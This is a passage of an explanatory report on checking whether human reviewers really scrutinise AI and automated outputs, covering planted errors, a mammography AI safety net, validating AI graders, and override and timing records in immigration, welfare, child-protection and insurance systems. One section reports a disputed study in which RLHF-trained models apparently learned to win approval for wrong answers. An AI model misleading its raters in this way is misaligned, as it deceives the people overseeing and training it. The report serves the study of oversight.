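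The projections make weapons less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

One study found an average hit rate of 88% at a European airport and cited rates of about 80% to 90% from earlier studies. Screeners who find more projected threats also do better in certification tests, which supports using the hit rate to compare screeners. The data can also reveal problems with working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which performance on projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

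The 88% hit rate for projected weapons may differ from the rate for real ones, because some projected images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. About 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 8% when the weapon was inside a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

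Unrealistic projections are generally easier to find, so the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners could also learn to look for flaws in the projections instead of for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, but recommend placing more projections inside bags. Another option is to prepare complete images of bags with weapons and check them in advance, though this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

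A hit rate also ignores false alarms. In separate work, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using measures of sensitivity rather than the hit rate alone.

Real weapons are so rare that it is hard to show directly that projections help screeners catch them. The case for projections relies mostly on laboratory studies of rare targets and general research on feedback. Airport projections also provide little evidence about automation bias, because the screeners search images that carry no AI verdict. For AI review, they are useful as a long-running example of how to plant errors at scale.

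### Running a programme of planted errors

The airport experience suggests that realism deserves the most attention when planting errors. The AI's own past mistakes are a good source, once someone has independently confirmed them. But an organisation mostly knows about the mistakes its reviewers caught, and a set made only of those will be too easy. The set should also include errors discovered through appeals, audits or later events.

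Someone also has to confirm that each planted error really is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a procedure for this, developed for a test of whether AI models notice flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. Reviewers saw an original design and an altered one side by side and chose the sounder. They then learned what the planted flaw was and rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An exam board could ask experienced markers to compare a correct essay mark with a planted one in the same way, and discard any planted mark they disagree about.

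The safest way to prevent harm is to use closed cases, as Duolingo did. With live cases, the software has to cancel the planted assessment before it can delay a result or trigger a letter. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular "anomaly injections", provided they don't affect individuals or harm reviewers' performance, and advises recording reviewers' accuracy and speed each time. Organisations also need to keep planted assessments out of the AI's training data, because if a reviewer upholds a fake flag, the next model may learn to make the same mistake.

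*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option. In these, an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This could show whether reviewers who have spotted an error stand by their judgement, which the Duolingo experiment did not test.

The right number of planted errors depends on their purpose. Suppose an AI grader gets 20 of every 1,000 essays wrong. Planting 20 more errors doubles the number that markers see, which may make them better at catching both real and planted errors. A one-off audit would then overestimate how well markers normally catch errors, so it should use few planted errors. In a permanent programme, the improvement is useful, but it may disappear if the planting stops.

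Telling reviewers immediately that they missed a planted error helps them learn, but it also shows them what planted errors look like, so an audit should save feedback until the end. In a permanent programme, feedback that covers only planted errors teaches reviewers that rejecting is always safe. The programme could correct this by including assessments that someone has confirmed as right and telling reviewers when they reject one.

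The number of plants needed for a reliable estimate is larger than many organisations might expect. If p is the expected miss rate and e is the acceptable margin of error, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

An organisation needs about 246 independent planted errors to estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points. With one planted error per 100 essays, a team that marks 1,000 essays a week would take almost 25 weeks to review all 246.

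Results for planted errors reviewed by the same person aren't fully independent, because a careless reviewer will miss many of them. The required number of planted errors must therefore be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With 20 planted errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, the total rises from 246 to about 480.

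Comparing two screens takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 15%, an organisation needs about 900 planted errors for each screen, before allowing for clustering. Individual miss rates are also hard to estimate. If a reviewer misses four of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%, which is too wide to justify disciplining them.

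Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, and mention updates to the AI and changes in personnel as possible occasions. An update is a particularly good reason to repeat them, because the new model may make mistakes unlike the errors planted in earlier tests.

### A safety net in German breast screening

Hospitals can sometimes study how reviewers respond to an AI without planting errors, because later tests show whether a patient had the disease. The largest example is PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast-screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

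Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall her for more tests. In the study, the AI tagged examinations it classified as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also provided a safety net for examinations it classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without an alert. The software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the warning.

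| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Warning shown after an unsuspicious reading | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings, so they neither ignored them nor approved them automatically. About half of the accepted warnings did not lead to a recall, which limited the harm from accepting a wrong one. Among women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group.

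Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Most may have been, but each woman had two readers, and the second might have caught some. Some of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected may also have been right, which would mean the radiologists dismissed those cancers twice. Only the planned follow-up of two to three years can show how many. Until then, nobody can calculate how well radiologists told right warnings from wrong ones.

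The study also compared 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read with the AI software against 201,079 whose examinations both radiologists read without it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

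These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4). Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination after they could see the "normal" tag. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers learned of this habit during the study and had to change their analysis.

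The new analysis gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The result was similar under several alternative methods. A placebo test, in which the estimated effect should have been zero, gave 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The adjustment also can't account for unrecorded reasons why an examination fell into one group, such as a radiologist opening the AI software when an image looked difficult, and only random assignment could rule those out.

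Detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Some of these women may have had treatment they didn't need.

The "normal" tag showed radiologists the AI's verdict first, which may have led some of them to overlook cancers. Among tagged examinations, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (about 23 per 100,000). Radiologists who saw the tag typically spent only 16 seconds on the examination, compared with 30 on one that the AI had not classified. But the counts are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and the AI group sent a slightly larger share of tagged examinations to a consensus conference, which doesn't suggest carelessness.

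Eisemann and colleagues believe that delaying the warning until after the first reading limits automation bias. PRAIM could not test this, because no group of radiologists saw the warnings before reading the images. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first gave no protection. The safety net has two advantages over that experiment's design: its warnings appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and each marked a specific area the radiologist could look at again.

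## Checking AI graders against human labels

Most AI grading has no equivalent of a biopsy, which can settle whether a warning on a mammogram was right. Whether a chatbot's reply was polite or an essay deserves 80 marks is a matter of judgement, so developers check the grader by comparing its labels with people's. This check works only if people choose their labels independently of the grader.

Developers use AI graders to evaluate models and to train them. In evaluation, the grader scores a model's outputs against written criteria, and developers use the average score to judge whether a new version is better. Grading mistakes make that score misleading. In training, the scores serve as a reward, and the model learns to produce whatever scores higher, including outputs the grader rewarded by mistake.

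Graders have the same faults as other language models. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that slightly rewording a grader's instructions can change its judgements. Jain and colleagues (2025) found that graders recognise good outputs much more reliably than bad ones. Such a grader can agree with people 90% of the time simply because 90% of the outputs are good.

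Checking one AI grader against another isn't enough, because they may share a weakness. In Baumann, Pei and colleagues' *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores for conference papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Having a language model rewrite the papers without adding new science raised the AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

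### How a visible label inflates agreement

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 outputs without seeing the AI grader's labels, and they match the grader on 800. Now suppose they see the grader's labels first, and still agree on those 800 but also accept its label on 60% of the other 200. That adds 120 agreements, which raises measured agreement from 80% to 92% even though the grader hasn't improved.

If *a* is the agreement without the label on screen and *k* is the share of would-be disagreements in which reviewers keep the grader's label, then

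measured agreement = a + (1 − a)k

Calculating *a* from the measured figure requires knowing *k*. If the measured figure is 92% and *k* is zero, *a* is also 92%. If *k* is 0.84, *a* is 50%, the same as random guessing on evenly balanced yes-or-no labels.

Some of the 120 changes may be improvements, but the 92% would still not say how often the grader matches an independent judgement.

Showing reviewers one grader's answers also distorts comparisons between graders. Suppose a second grader also agrees with the unaided labels 80% of the time on the same yes-or-no task, but makes unrelated mistakes. Measured against the labels of reviewers who saw the first grader's answers, the first grader scores 92% and the second about 73%, so a developer would pick the first only because reviewers had seen its answers.

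### People's labels with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this influence in an experiment with 410 online workers. The main part used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. For each quote, workers chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

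One group worked unaided. The other three saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. One of these groups saw them as a plain list, one as a list credited to AI, and one already highlighted on the answer form.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

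The F1 score combines the share of GPT-4's themes that people also chose with the share of people's themes that GPT-4 found. A score of 1 is a perfect match. When Llama, another language model, made the suggestions, its F1 score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79.

The formula above implies that majorities adopted roughly 68% to 78% of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have left out, so the 60% in the example is not extreme. Majority voting may have made the suggestions' influence on each person look stronger than it was. For example, if a suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing a theme from 40% to 70%, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 32% to 84%. Adding more reviewers does not protect against this influence when all of them see the same suggestion.

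The suggestions also changed what labelers found in the conversations. A majority of unaided labelers found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while a majority of those who saw the plain list found this in 19. A health department using the second set of labels would form a different view of what persuades people.

Suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about the suggestions' quality. Workers who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't.

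These themes had no right answer, unlike the emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and unaided workers often disagreed with each other. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions may have added some reasonable themes that they would otherwise have overlooked. The assisted labels may therefore have been no worse than the unaided ones, but the experiment still shows that a developer can't use them as evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task. Experts might also resist the suggestions better than online workers did.

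### Project Kaleidoscope: choosing a label instead of approving one

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built a review screen intended to reduce this influence. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, describe the workflow around it, which public bodies can use to test applications such as a chatbot for staff questions:

1. The user describes the application and sets a rubric, meaning the criteria and the labels a reply can receive.
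2. The software writes test questions in the style of different kinds of user and collects the application's replies.
3. An AI grader proposes labels for the replies.
4. A reviewer labels a sample of the replies, 20% by default. The screen displays the proposed labels and highlights claims in the reply, but it has no approve or reject button, so the reviewer must select a label from the rubric.
5. Three candidate graders label the same sample, and the software compares their labels with the reviewer's.
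6. Graders that match the reviewer well enough vote on the application's score. If none does, the software withholds the score.

Step 4 makes agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort, which should help reviewers who have doubts but avoid the work of rejecting. It doesn't reduce anchoring, because the reviewer has already seen the proposed label. When a rubric has only two labels, selecting "accurate" beside a proposed "accurate" is hardly different from approving it.

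Nobody has tested whether the choice of labels reduces automation bias. Tan and colleagues describe a three-week pilot with eight users, about 180 test questions and 40 human-reviewed replies. Five of the six users who answered a questionnaire said the software made evaluation more efficient. Tan and colleagues state that the pilot was not a controlled comparison and did not validate the evaluations.

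They tested the graders separately on 108 pairs of questions and answers, which two people had labelled for 14 qualities. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether an answer was well structured, the two people had a kappa of 0.67 with each other, and the best grader averaged 0.55 with them. On whether an answer was specific or generic, the figures were 0.32 and 0.37. A low score on the second quality is weak evidence of a bad grader, because the people didn't agree on what they were looking for. The graders' figures are somewhat inflated, since they are the best of many combinations of models and instructions tried on the same 108 pairs.

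The threshold in step 6 is a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) above 0.5. A grader that approves everything can't pass on a two-label rubric, because it scores zero for the label it never uses and so can't average more than 0.5. The threshold is much weaker against guessing. The pilot asked each tester for at least 30 questions, and 20% of 30 is six replies. If each label is correct for three of the six, a grader that picks labels by coin toss has a 34% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three such graders passes is 72%. Showing reviewers a grader's labels makes it even easier for that grader, or a similar one, to pass. Tan and colleagues present the threshold as a local quality check, not as proof that a grader is correct, and encourage teams to set their own.

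### A staged protocol for business cases

A benchmark of business school questions takes the opposite approach and hides the grader's work until people have done their own. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, collected 615 questions from 238 teaching cases. For each question, a language model turned the instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI grader marked other models' answers against it. Three people with training in grading business cases then checked a sample in seven steps:

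1. They read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, and said whether the question and solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own checklist of at least three criteria.
3. They saw the model's answer for the first time and marked which of their criteria it met.
4. They saw the automated checklist and rated it acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable.
5. They saw the grader's score and its reasoning, and rated them on the same scale.
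6. They compared the two checklists side by side.
7. They compared the two scores and said which they preferred, or that the two were equivalent.

Only the scores from step 3 are independent of the grader. Their rank correlation with the grader's scores was 0.54, and 40% were within ten percentage points of them. People agreed with each other only slightly more often, as 46.7% of pairs were that close. The grader was more lenient than people by 6.4 points on average.

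The grader looks much better in the later steps. Reviewers rated every automated checklist and 96% of the automated scores at least mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred the grader's score or called it equivalent to their own. They may simply tolerate differences in scores, since two teachers can give the same answer marks 15 points apart and each accept the other's. A fluent justification may also have swayed them. Attaching deliberately wrong scores to some answers in step 5 would help distinguish these explanations, because reviewers who are merely tolerant should still reject those scores.

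The protocol also had no comparison group that saw the grader's score before marking, so the effect of this order is unknown. The published results cover only ten answers, each marked by all three people. Treated as a sample of ten, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

People used their own checklists, so their scores may differ from the grader's because the grader applied its checklist badly or because the two checklists had different criteria. Having people also mark the answer with the grader's checklist, before they see its score, would distinguish these two causes.

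Patel and colleagues claim only that the grader is good enough to track relative progress. As evidence, they report that three AI graders ranked the three main models in the same order, though the graders agreed only moderately on individual questions. The matching rankings make it less likely that the order depends on one grader's biases, but they don't rule out a bias that all three graders share.

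### Criteria that change during grading

Having people write their criteria before they see an answer keeps the answer from influencing the criteria. But this method relies on people knowing in advance what they want, and Shankar and colleagues found that they often don't.

EvalGen is a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks automated checks that match those marks. Nine professionals who build software with language models tried it on a task in which a model had to list well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. As they marked outputs, they thought of new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another wanted to ban hashtags, but became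 unsure what the rule should be after seeing outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike".

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants changed their earlier marks. One thought an output was fine but gave it a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks. The study was small and used one main task, so it doesn't show how common drift is, but it gives two reasons to be careful when validating a grader.

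Reviewers may apply different criteria at the end of a session than at the start, and this inconsistency will look like disagreement with the grader. A team can reduce this drift by marking a practice batch without AI labels and settling the criteria before starting the validation. Drift can also look like anchoring, because a reviewer who changes a mark after seeing the grader's label might have changed it anyway. To estimate how often that happens, the team can ask some reviewers to recheck their marks without seeing the label.

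### When approvals become training data

Mistaken approvals do more damage when a developer trains on them. In the example of 1,000 outputs, if the unaided reviewers were right about all 200 disputed labels, reviewers who see the grader's label first correct 80 of its mistakes and approve the other 120. If the developer retrains the grader on these labels, it learns from the 80 corrections, but it also learns the 120 mistakes as though people had independently verified them. The next check against labels made in the same way will count those mistakes as correct.

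A similar loop can affect the models that people grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If people regularly accept a certain kind of wrong answer, such as one with confident but invented evidence, training can make such answers more common. Random rating errors do less harm because they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

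Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an experiment in which this seemed to happen. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the task and reward, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer about 24 points more often after training. For programs, the rise was 18 points.

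*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on these results. They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for a model to earn rewards without doing the task. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

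The 24-point figure is therefore no longer good evidence of how much RLHF misleads people, although one corrected experiment can't show that the effect never occurs. The case for keeping mistaken approvals out of training data now depends more on the reasoning than on Wen and colleagues' measurements.

### A validation design

An organisation can measure the inflation in its own review process by hiding the grader's labels from reviewers for part of the work, as Schroeder and colleagues did. The design needs only a random split and some extra labels:

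1. Settle the criteria on a practice batch, and stop changing the grader.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs and split it at random into a blind subset and an assisted subset.
3. Have reviewers label the blind subset without the grader's label, score or reasoning, and the assisted subset on the usual screen. Assign reviewers to both at random, so that one subset doesn't get the better reviewers.
4. Have a second person label part of the blind subset, also without the grader's label, to find out how often people agree with each other.
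5. Calculate the grader's agreement with reviewers in each subset, and subtract.

If *B* is the agreement in the blind subset, *A* the agreement in the assisted subset, and *n* the number of outputs in each, the difference and its approximate 95% margin of error are

difference = A − B

margin = 1.96 × √[A(1 − A)/n_A + B(1 − B)/n_B]

If agreement is 92% in one subset (A) and 80% in the other (B), with 200 outputs in each, the difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The share of disagreements that the screen removed, *k* in the earlier formula, is (A − B)/(1 − B), or 60%. The margin should be wider if each reviewer labels many outputs, because labels from the same person aren't fully independent, as with planted errors.

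The organisation should report 80%, not 92%, as the grader's agreement with people. It should also compare that figure with how often two people agree, because 80% is good if they agree 82% of the time and poor if they agree 97% of the time.

The difference alone doesn't show whether the usual screen makes labels better or worse. To find out, an experienced reviewer can label a random sample from both subsets without seeing anyone else's labels. If the assisted labels match this reviewer's more often than the blind ones do, the screen is probably helping, which is a reason to keep it for everyday work, but the blind subset is still needed to judge the grader.

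A random sample may contain too few of the outputs that matter most. If the grader fails only 5% of replies, a random sample of 200 for blind labelling will include about ten failures. The organisation can instead sample 100 replies that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, then weight the results by how common each grade is. If people agree with 90% of the passes and 50% of the failures, overall agreement is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%, or 88%. The organisation should report both agreement rates as well, because the overall figure doesn't show that people disagreed with half of the failures.

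Blind labels can also correct the grader's scores. Suppose the grader passes 84% of a chatbot's 5,000 replies. In a simple random sample of those replies that people label blind, the grader passes 85% and people pass 77%. The grader's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and subtracting that from 84% gives a corrected rate of about 76%. These labels have to stay out of the grader's training data, or the next validation will need a new set.

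## Records of review in use, and what reviewers say

Few organisations plant errors or collect blind labels. Most have only what staff say about the work and ordinary records, such as how often staff overruled the system and how long each decision took. These sources take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. In a dispute over a British immigration tool, the two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from the same user guides.

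### IPIC and the cost of rejecting a recommendation

The UK Home Office's tool for Identifying and Prioritising Immigration Cases (IPIC) helps officials decide which case to act on next. According to the Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the tool applies "business rules", each of which recommends a possible next action by including or excluding certain conditions. A rule searches the widest possible pool of records, managers can narrow the results, and IPIC lists them in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

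Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The campaign group found this in documents it obtained after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. It argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting, and asks what would stop staff who face targets and backlogs from approving recommendations simply because it is less work.

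The worry about explanations is consistent with the emissions experiment, in which people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took extra effort. But requiring explanations may also help to find faults in IPIC. The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", so its mistakes should come from faulty rules or data. A rule that omits an important condition will be wrong in every case where that condition matters, and a few well-explained rejections could reveal the omission. The Home Office could keep this benefit and reduce the imbalance in effort by asking for reasons for some acceptances too.

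The different time limits are harder to interpret, and Privacy International's article doesn't say how long either period is. Being able to undo a rejection makes rejecting less risky for the official, which could encourage rejections. The longer limit also gives colleagues more time to change a rejection to an acceptance. But the rule gives officials less time to correct a false acceptance than a wrongful rejection, which is the wrong way round if acting against the wrong person is the worse mistake.

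Officials also need something reliable to check a recommendation against. Privacy International says that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If a rule selects someone because of a wrong status, the recommendation will look correct to an official who checks the same record.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says that staff make the decisions, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate recommendations, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. This doesn't contradict Privacy International's argument, because officials could still have a target for cases completed, which would give them a reason to choose whichever answer is quicker.

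The Home Office adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, which staff must still enter in the main casework system. This step could protect people if whoever enters the action looks at the case again, but if they only copy the accepted recommendation, it adds work without a second judgement. The extra work could also make accepting slower than rejecting, depending on who does it and how long the explanation for a rejection has to be.

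The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says IPIC helps prioritise cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The department also denies using the business rules for decisions on removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. The ICO sided with the Home Office on this point, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not test how carefully officials review recommendations.

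The Home Office checks IPIC's data and rules each year by taking a random sample from a rule or feature. This can find a bad rule, but it can't show whether officials would have caught the resulting mistakes unless someone also compares the sample with the officials' decisions.

### The complaint

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025, alleges that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), which the Home Office uses when reviewing whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag.

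According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the EMRT calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum period for the tag. It then recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device they carry, which requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a recommendation to keep the tag, the person could stay tagged for months longer than necessary.

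Despite its headline, the Computer Weekly article does not quote the ICO confirming that it had opened an investigation. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint still gave no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools in use or on trial that October. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian story, the Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions, that the department regularly evaluates its tools, and that it planned to publish updated results. Those results would help settle the argument about IPIC if they included how often officials accept its wrong recommendations.

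### Clerks who rarely changed the category

An override rate is the share of a system's assessments that reviewers change or reject. One of the lowest on record comes from Poland, where job centres began sorting unemployed people into three categories in 2014. A clerk asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers, and software computed a category that determined what help the person could receive. The clerk could change the category.

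Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) report in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that clerks changed the category the computer assigned in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. The rate could be this low because clerks accepted whatever the computer produced, because the category was nearly always right, or because the law gave clerks little room to use a different one.

The figure becomes more informative beside an estimate of how often the software was wrong. Let v be the share of assessments that reviewers overrule and e the share that are wrong. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of assessments they overruled, so when e is larger than v,

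share of errors missed ≥ 1 − v/e

With v at 0.58%, the minimum share of errors that the clerks missed would be:

| Categories that were wrong | Errors missed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 94% |

These figures are the most favourable possible for the clerks, because every change is treated as correcting an error. A job centre could estimate e by having experienced staff, working blind, categorise a random sample of people.

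The same reasoning applies to high override rates. If reviewers overrule 20% of assessments and only 5% are wrong, they have rejected correct assessments in at least 15% of all cases. An organisation that sets a minimum override rate to prove that its staff think for themselves may therefore force them to reject correct assessments.

Clerks may also have changed categories in ways the rate doesn't include. A clerk who disagreed with the likely result could have rephrased a question or entered a borderline answer differently, so that the software computed the category the clerk wanted and logged no override.

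### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the comparison that the Polish figure lacks. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool introduced in 2016 uses county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home. For some time, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

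*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the tool should have displayed. Screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

An overall override rate couldn't have shown this. The fault had the same effect as planting errors, but it happened by accident in real cases, so there was no risk that screeners had noticed they were being tested.

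Several factors may have helped the screeners. They had the caller's allegations, which the score left out, and they could look at the family's records themselves. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these factors because none was randomly assigned.

Screeners might have overruled even more of the wrong scores if they hadn't needed a supervisor's approval. A corrected score is still only the tool's estimate, so it doesn't show whether a child was in danger. The study is good evidence that screeners could tell when a score didn't fit a case, but weaker evidence that their decisions protected children.

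### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim

Review times can be more conclusive than override rates, but mostly when they are very short. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the American health insurer Cigna for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company would pay for and flagged mismatches. Company doctors signed the denials in batches.

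Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds, or about 0.2 seconds each.

A low average review time can include a few careful reviews among many instant ones, but it limits how many there can be. If the average is m seconds, at most m/t of the cases can have taken t seconds or longer. Suppose that opening a patient's file and reading the relevant part takes at least 30 seconds. With an average of 1.2 seconds, the doctors could have done this for at most 1.2/30, or 4%, of the claims. All 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each.

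Cigna disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures and sped up payment to physicians. Although a rejected claim could still leave a patient with the bill, Cigna pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care.

The company's defence is plausible for denials that depend only on whether two codes match. Software can check that without a doctor, and the denial may well be correct, but the doctor's signature then adds nothing. If a denial depends on whether the patient needed the test, the doctor has to look at the patient's file, and 1.2 seconds is not enough. The timing therefore shows that the doctors did not medically review most claims individually. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

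Longer review times are much weaker evidence of review quality. In the emissions experiment, people spent nearly a minute on each figure and still missed most of the errors they needed to know a rule to catch. Recorded time can also include interruptions, such as a phone call. A shorter review can also be better, as in the Los Angeles court experiment, where links to the evidence made law students faster and more accurate.

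The number of reviews completed is even less informative. Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly show that officials used the EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. Nobody can tell whether each review took minutes or hours without knowing how many officials shared the work.

### Errors that staff had no way to report

Records also depend on whether staff can enter a correction. The Home Office discovered this with Helios, a border watchlist system it introduced in October 2024. Helios is a database and doesn't recommend decisions, but the problem could affect the records of any review system.

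Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected inaccurate records in real time. With Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and border staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. They were also told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong, as the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* explains.

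In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. It set up a temporary reporting system, and by March 2026 staff had raised more than 6,500 incidents and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

Anyone who counted formal corrections before that would have found very few, and might have concluded that the data were accurate. The same could happen with an AI tool that makes rejection difficult, because reviewers reject less often and the tool's owner then cites the low number of rejections as evidence of quality. An organisation should therefore compare its override rate before and after it changes the rejection form. A sudden rise after the form becomes shorter would suggest that staff had been keeping doubts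 to themselves.

### What reviewers can say about their own work

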